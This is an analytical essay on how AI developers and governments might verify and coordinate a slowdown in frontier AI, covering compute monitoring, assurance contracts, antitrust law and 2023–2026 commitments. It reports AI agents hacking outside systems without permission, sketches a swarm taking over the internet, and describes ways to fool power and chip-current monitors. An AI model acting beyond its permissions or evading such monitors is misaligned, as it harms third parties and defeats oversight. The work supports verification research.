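The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In one example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous than private information when decisiveness passes 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 percent chance of winning. States are never worse off, and are usually safer, when they don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them.

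The race to build long-range missiles in the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In response, the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. South Africa's secret nuclear programme, by contrast, did not set off a race with its rivals, who did not know how far behind they were. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate the model, not to test it.

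The leading US AI companies are only a few months apart, so if the race among them is decisive, publishing exactly how capable their unreleased models are could push them to go faster.

### Data centres and power

Large data centres are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection changes with size, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

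| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not test data centres that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they cannot rule out 100,000.

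A satellite can show that a data centre exists but not what it is computing. Power use can give a clue, because large training runs alternate between heavy computation and communication about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. The simulated meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

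An operator could hide the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87 percent of these runs within a day. In small training tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing power for the same result. The extra computing helps an agreement by making cheating less rewarding. If it lowered T from 5 to 4, the tolerable lag at d = 0.9 would rise from six quarters to ten.

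*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a similar idea on a real chip. The monitor learned the pattern of the chip's electric current during permitted work and raised an alarm when the current deviated from it. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test involved one chip training one small model. At the same rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine or filter them.

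Kimpson also found that an operator can defeat the monitor by secretly training a model while inspectors record the permitted work, because the monitor can then learn to treat training as normal. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm level completely hid one kind of training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

### Chip records

Chip records can point to data centres that satellites miss. Few firms can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of them, three firms make their high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could follow every new chip from factory to data centre, and that secret factories for frontier chips are not feasible today.

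The chips that already exist are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it identified contained only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after a more thorough search. That is many times the number a hidden frontier project might need. Records also can't show what a chip is doing or whether its owner has rented it out.

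### Reports and evaluators inside companies

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies report how they use their computing power, perhaps every two weeks, and that outside auditors check the figures. In one of its examples, a company that is slowing down cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing power and uses 51 percent to serve customers.

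Such reports would reveal a shift that satellites could not detect, but the reports depend on how a company classifies its work. A company could label capabilities research as safety research, or run some of it on someone else's chips, without intending to deceive anyone. Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent.

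Evaluators who work inside a company can look at unreleased models, training methods and incidents. Anthropic has pledged to allow such evaluators, and Amodei calls embedding them the key step for verifying promises to slow down. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Embedded evaluators would still miss projects that staff kept from them, and they can't watch a company or military programme that won't let them in.

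### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about secret projects that leave no physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A US programme for reporting financial crime offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but nobody can predict when someone will come forward. It works best when a project needs many people and some of them disapprove. A small team of loyal researchers could keep a secret longer, especially if AI systems did most of the work.

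### Better algorithms and unreleased models

A developer can also improve its AI without a large new training run. Scher cites a study that found that about half of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would probably need more chips before it could rely on its discoveries.

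Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. If that number halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 6,000 in four years, too few for satellites to find reliably. An agreement that limited only computing power would have to keep lowering its limits, and each reduction would make violations harder to detect.

Power meters also can't show whether a company is using AI to do AI research. They can distinguish training from inference, which means running a model that is already trained, but AI systems use inference both to do research and to serve customers. A company could therefore pass a test for hidden training while an unreleased model was helping it build the next one. Detecting this would require internal records or an evaluator inside the company.

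### Is AI easier to monitor than weapons?

Frontier training currently needs huge buildings, a lot of electricity and chips from a few suppliers. Private companies own many of the data centres, which should make inspections less sensitive than visits to military bases. A monitor on a chip could respond within seconds, and software could check a company's records without showing them to a foreign inspector. Scher estimates that probably tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, so it would not be impossible to interview them.

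Scher nevertheless thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. Unlike a warship, an AI data centre may be used for ordinary business. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe how this complicates arms control, because states want to limit military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones. AI models are also far easier to copy than missiles.

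I think cheating would be fairly easy to notice in large training runs, at least for now, but hard to notice in research. If an agreement limited training on tens of thousands of chips, violations would leave physical evidence. Detecting violations of a ban on discovering better algorithms would depend much more on people disclosing them.

### What inspectors could use today

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think the last three could be used with relatively little preparation. Cheats could probably get around the first three until researchers had solved several technical problems.

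Those problems remained largely unsolved in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, including meters built into chips and ways to prove how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for recording all data that enters or leaves a data centre, but leaves open how to check the computations inside it and how to rule out secret communication devices. Amodo is building a pilot system that would repeat some of a data centre's computations to check whether they match what its operator declared. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such systems.

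Inspectors could use cruder methods sooner. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

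Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off much more easily than they can work out what it is computing, but shutting it down also stops it from serving customers. If that lowered R from 3 to 2.5, the tolerable lag at d = 0.9 would fall from six quarters to four. Inspectors would quickly notice if a known data centre started up again, but they might take much longer to find an undeclared one.

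## Can a promise be made to depend on the promises of others?

Inspection can show a party that others are keeping a deal, but it does not persuade anyone to hold back first. A conditional commitment removes the need to go first, because it takes effect only if enough others make the same promise. From 2005 to 2015, the website PledgeBank let strangers promise to do something if a stated number of others did it too.

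Economists call the formal version an assurance contract, which Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed in 1989. People pledge money towards a public good. If the pledges reach a set total, the organiser collects the money and provides the good. If they fall short, everyone keeps their money.

### How many signatures should it take?

In the ten-party example, a party that holds back alone ends up 4.5 worse off. An assurance contract removes that risk if it requires at least three signatures to take effect, since three is the smallest number of parties that gain by holding back together.

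| Signatures needed | Each signer gets | Each outsider gets | If one signer pulls out and the rest go ahead, each of them gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 9 | −1.5 |
| 7 | 13.5 | 21 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 22.5 | – | 19.5 |

If the contract needs only three of the ten parties to sign, the signers bear the burden while the other seven free ride, so each party would rather leave the signing to someone else. If it needs all ten, no one can free ride, because a single refusal cancels the deal and the party that refused gets nothing. A party that signs gets 22.5 if the other nine sign and loses nothing if they don't.

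Even so, a party that expects someone else to refuse gets 0 whether it signs or not, so it may not bother to sign. The contract can then fail because everyone expects it to. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy called a dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor pays the signers if the contract fails and charges them a fee if it succeeds. Suppose the sponsor pays each signer 1 if fewer than ten sign and charges each signer 2 if all ten do. A party then gets either 1 or 20.5 if it signs and 0 if it refuses, so signing is the dominant choice.

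In this example, that works only if the contract requires everyone to sign. If it requires only seven signatures and already has them, an eighth party would get 16.5 by signing, even without a fee, and 21 by staying out.

An assurance contract also addresses only the fear that too few will sign. An organiser can hold people's money until the target is reached, but nobody can collect a developer's future restraint in advance. Parties that worry about cheating after the deal begins still need inspection and some penalty.

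### The holdout

Suppose nine parties have signed a contract that needs ten, and the tenth refuses. Under the contract, all ten go back to racing and get 0. But the nine could write a new contract among themselves and get 19.5 each. The holdout would then get 27, more than the 22.5 it would get by signing. A party that foresees this will refuse, and every party can reason the same way. If seven refuse, the last three will have a deal worth only 1.5 to each. The threat to abandon the deal is then credible, because if one more left, the other two would lose 1.5 each by going ahead.

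Delay could make the threat believable in a larger group. Suppose the payoffs recur every quarter, and everyone gets 0 while the nine negotiate a new deal. With a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, a one-quarter delay does not deter the holdout, because 27 × 0.9 is 24.3, which is more than 22.5, but a two-quarter delay does, because 27 × 0.81 is about 21.9. The nine also lose by waiting, so they would shorten the delay if they could. The delay therefore has to come from something outside their control, such as the time legislatures take to ratify a treaty.

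The nine could instead promise in advance to pay a penalty if they made a smaller deal. The penalty would have to exceed 19.5 for each of them and go to an outsider who would insist on collecting it. If it went to the signers, they could agree to waive the penalty.

No such device is needed if one outsider can undo everyone else's restraint. If a lone racer did more than 19.5 worth of damage to each of the other nine, they really would abandon the deal, and the tenth party would do better to sign. A close rival could undo a long pause in AI development this way but could not undo a fund for safety research, so a demand for full participation is more believable for a pause.

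### Minimum participation in treaties

Many treaties take effect only after enough countries have ratified them. The Kyoto Protocol needed at least 55 countries, including enough industrial countries to account for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 percent and Russia about 17 percent. Once the United States refused to ratify, the others could not reach 55 percent without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia to join the WTO. The emissions requirement protected countries from starting with too few partners, but it also gave Russia a chance to bargain.

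Kyoto's clause applied only to the treaty's start. When Canada left in 2012, the remaining members carried on, much as the nine would in the example. To discourage withdrawal, a clause would have to suspend everyone's obligations when membership fell below the minimum.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Several have not, including the United States and China, so the treaty is still not in force. Its members have kept the requirement, but this has not persuaded the holdouts to ratify, since the threat of having no deal only puts pressure on countries that want one.

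### "I will if you will" in the laboratory

A promise can also depend on how much others do. Suppose each party proposes a level of restraint, and the lowest proposal binds everyone. In the ten-party example, a party that raised its restraint alone by a tenth of the full amount would lose 0.45. If its proposal were the lowest, and a tenth below the next lowest, raising it to match would increase the restraint of all ten parties by a tenth, and the party would gain 2.25. If another party had proposed less, the party would lose nothing by raising its own proposal.

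*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tested this rule in experiments with 500 participants in Munich. Groups of four decided how much to invest in a common project. Each unit invested returned between 0.4 and 0.8 units to each player, so a selfish player would invest nothing, although all four would gain if everyone invested. In the main experiment, the players differed in wealth and in how much they benefited.

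Before investing, players could join a three-minute negotiation. In one version, each participant promised an amount they chose themselves, as governments do under the Paris Agreement. In another, participants tried to agree on a list that set a separate amount for each of them and took effect only if all accepted it. In the third, each participant proposed a common minimum, and the lowest proposal applied to all participants.

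| Average investment, as a share of the best level for the group | Own promises | Tailored list | Lowest common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises binding | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Promises not binding | 34% | 34% | 52% |

Between 82 and 89 percent of players joined the negotiation in every version, so the common minimum did not succeed by attracting more people. The tailored list was also a conditional commitment, but only 43 percent of those negotiations produced an agreement when promises were binding, though the groups that did agree committed to 87 percent of the best level. Groups had difficulty deciding who should do how much. When all four players were identical, the tailored list did about as well as the common minimum, at 58 and 57 percent.

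Players also promised more when they didn't have to keep their word. Those who chose their own amounts promised 40 percent of the best level when promises were binding. When promises weren't binding, they promised 65 percent but invested only 34 percent.

AI companies would find a common minimum harder to define. An equal pause would preserve the leader's advantage, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard may race even if the leader stops. The laggard would want easier terms than the leader, but most groups with the tailored list failed because they had to bargain over different terms for each party. The lowest-proposal rule also lets one reluctant participant limit everyone to what it proposes. For this reason, Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that climate negotiators begin with a club of major players. Their experiment does not show how the rule would work in a larger group.

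### Pledges without conditions

The Paris Agreement relies on governments reviewing one another's targets rather than on conditional promises. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested a similar process with 195 students in groups of five. Each student had 20 chips, 15 worth €1 and the rest €0.10. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Each chip contributed also returned €0.05 to every member. Keeping all their chips was still best for each individual, but each would earn €24 if everyone contributed all their chips and €14.50 if nobody contributed any.

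Each group chose a target. Its members made non-binding pledges and then contributed in two rounds. In three versions of the experiment, members also graded one another from 1 to 6, after the pledges, between the rounds or at the end.

Reviews raised pledges more reliably than contributions. Grading after the pledges or between the rounds did not significantly change what players gave. Groups that expected grades at the end gave 19 percent more than groups without reviews, and their average probability of disaster was 62 percent instead of 84 percent. With only ten groups in each of these two versions, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.112).

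The players did respond to one another, cutting their contributions in the second round when someone gave little in the first. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first round as a free rider. The six groups that failed to get above 50 chips averaged 1.7 free riders, while the eleven that reached 75 averaged 0.1. Without a contract that sets a minimum contribution, people who cooperate only if others do can spread defection as well as restraint.

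### What have AI companies made their restraint depend on?

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected, but did not promise, to slow or temporarily halt its work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The systems needed to verify this do not yet exist. A meaningful pause would also need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic did not name the developers or say how many would be enough.

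In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project was likely enough to succeed. The promise does not depend on whether others hold back. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), the charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and does not define which projects would qualify.

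Other statements have been less specific. Altman said in July 2026 that companies may have to pace development so that society can adapt, Axios reported. He spoke after a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face had led OpenAI to pause its own model training. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Amodei's plan, published that month, made limits on the pace of progress depend on coordination with other companies.

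If each company promises to slow down only when the others do, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises. To avoid this, their promises need a common trigger, such as a date on which a named group of companies will all accept the same limit. But such an agreement could be illegal.

### When a joint pause breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. A joint pause is, at least in form, an agreement to limit output.

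In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one model failed, its developer would pause, and so would other companies working on similar models. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each.

| Why companies pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
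| They have a contract with one another | High, because a court could find it illegal *per se* |
| Each has a contract with the same auditor, who tells them all when a model fails | Less than with a direct contract, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The law requires it | None |

A contract that does more to reassure the parties is also easier to attack in court. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that duties to notify rivals, checks on compliance and penalties for defection would help prove that competitors had made an agreement.

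Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market. But a company might have to face years of litigation to find out, and pay three times the damages if it lost.

Companies can respond to one another without an agreement, and US courts do not treat that alone as a conspiracy. One company could publicly slow down, and its rivals could choose to follow. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model works without an agreement because each company slows for its own benefit. But the first company to slow has no assurance that others will follow, which is the problem a conditional commitment was meant to solve.

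Most other cooperation on safety carries less legal risk. Felstead thinks courts would probably allow companies to share incident reports or test one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones they had already released.

### What government approval could change

A law requiring developers to stop at certain capability levels would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

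*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that Congress could instead amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act protects joint research from being judged illegal *per se* and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. An amendment could cover pauses that respond to specific dangers, have a time limit and are open to review. Alternatively, an exemption like the one for companies that share information about cyberattacks would protect warnings about dangerous models but would not clearly cover a joint pause.

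The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had opened an inquiry into new ones by June 2026. A company could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular proposal. Their approval would make a federal case less likely, but state attorneys general and private parties could still sue, and a later administration could reverse that position.

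Some writers oppose giving companies more freedom to cooperate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A joint slowdown could protect the leader's market position as well as the public. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants conditions to stop companies from using safety as a cover for collusion. The legal analyses cited here are all by Felstead, who is predicting how courts would apply older cases to a kind of agreement that those cases did not involve.

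A law can be conditional on the laws of other governments. Since 2007 a number of US states have passed laws that would give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of electors have done the same. Congress could likewise pass a limit on AI training that would take effect when China and other named countries adopted an equivalent one. American companies would not need an agreement among themselves, and no country would have to limit training before the others did. But a country that expected the others to adopt the limit without it would still have a reason to refuse.

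## What have AI companies and governments promised, and have they kept it?

AI companies have so far limited themselves mainly through voluntary commitments. In July 2023 the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to do more security testing, protect model weights as core intellectual property, watermark AI-generated sound and images, and report what their systems could and could not do, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Nine more companies had made similar commitments by the summer of 2024.

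Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They compared what each company had publicly disclosed with a detailed rubric for the eight commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. Companies did especially badly on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

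A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It might guard its weights well but publish little about how, because a description of its defences could help a thief. But a rival deciding whether to trust that company sees the same public record, so undisclosed safeguards would not reassure it. The commitments also put no limit on how fast a company could develop more capable models, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of whether companies keep promises that slow them down.

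At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had reached them. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out that the United States had no binding rules to make companies keep their promises. Several people told the publication that voluntary commitments were still a good first step, because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation. In 2025, the evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

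Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 led to a dispute over what the Seoul promises required. Google published its first safety report on the model some weeks after the release. That August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

### What if a rival does not hold back?

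OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and that it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. One company's careless release could therefore lead OpenAI to lower its safeguards, though the announcement would warn others of the change.

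Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders both believed it was ahead in the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy does not require Anthropic to delay when a rival is level with it, however dangerous its next model might be.

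Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

Both companies' clauses imply that holding back alone is worse than racing together, which is true in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did. This suggests a stag hunt, although the statement was not a promise.

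### A letter and an essay

Between July and November 2026, the companies and their employees made five main public statements about restraint.

| Statement | Who is bound, and to what | Who checks | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nobody: employees ask for tools to slow AI | – | – |
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | Anthropic, to admit outside evaluators | The evaluators | None |
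| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies, to four layers of controls | Staff, outside auditors, a board committee | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | At least nine companies and six governments, to test models and share warnings | National authorities, outside evaluators | None |
| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | Anthropic, to a delayed training run and a 14-day wait | Embedded evaluators | None |

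A company that broke one of these promises could still lose recruits, customers and the goodwill of officials. US law on deceptive statements might also apply to a company that claimed to be keeping a promise it had secretly broken. A company that openly changed its policy, as Anthropic did in February, would face less legal risk.

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,386 signatories. They wrote that AI research might soon become automated, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole frontier, but they did not promise to slow anything themselves. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the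 tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

Who signed the open letter is more informative than what it requested. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI also endorsed the effort as a company. OpenAI said it expected that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

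John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter to help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in a stag hunt, where a company that privately wants to slow down may keep racing because it thinks its rivals don't want to. But signing a letter is easy, and most signatories do not decide how fast their companies go. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

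In the September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for going further. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

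Under the plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

According to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed with the call by that night. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported it, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had come out against a slowdown two days earlier. Supporting the plan did not commit anyone to a specific slowdown, because Amodei put no numbers on the proposals until November. Neither the American nor the Chinese government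 took up the plan.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence) together with executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

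These controls might catch a dangerous model, but they would do little to reassure a competitor. The reports go to the company's own board, so rivals would not automatically learn that a signatory had ignored its auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they might share such information at those meetings. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, but an auditor who assesses a company's controls could see far less than an evaluator with an employee's access.

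The four layers also set no limit on speed, so Huang, who had opposed a slowdown less than three weeks earlier, could sign alongside Amodei. The accord resembles the "broad but shallow" treaties that Barrett described, which can have many members because each gives up little.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) shows that the signatories already have different hopes for it. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, but sets no date or condition for doing so.

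Signatories to the accord are asked to ensure that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways, and some of the companies were dealing with this kind of failure when they signed. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its models accessed outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. On the day of the signing, as Basu recounts, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That same day, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more independent.

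Altman, however, said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That could relieve some commercial pressure, since a listed company has to answer to more investors. But OpenAI was reportedly also trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors, who expect a return too.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a declaration by companies and governments. Accounts of who signed it differ. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adding the Japanese company Sakana AI.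 Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.

The United States and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI is on neither list. All three companies had signed the White House accord, so they had no general objection to voluntary safety promises. Fewer frontier companies signed the declaration than the accord, so even strict terms would have given the declaration's signers little assurance about their main competitors.

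Some of the terms are fairly specific. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut the models down, including during training and internal use. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. These measures could make a rival's restraint easier to see.

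Other terms are vague. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They acknowledge that people can strip safeguards from models and agree that addressing this is important, but do not say how they will do it. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

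Companies also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. How much this promise requires depends on the authority. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are American, and the US government did not sign.

A company loses almost nothing by staying out. The signatories plan to put evaluation tools and results in a public repository, which non-members such as Google and Meta could use as freely as members. Sharing them is sensible for safety, since better tests help everyone, but it gives outsiders no reason to join. The Montreal Protocol's members, by contrast, restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

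### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed a US law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. Officials could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei also proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait.

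Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. Compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly caused.

It is uncertain whether such a law will pass. Legislation has largely stalled, and Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. But Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

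Anthropic took several steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could filter misuse better.

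Amodei described these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could abandon them without breaking a promise. Compliance with the 14-day wait would also be hard to confirm without embedded evaluators, because a new model may still do safety and security work during that time.

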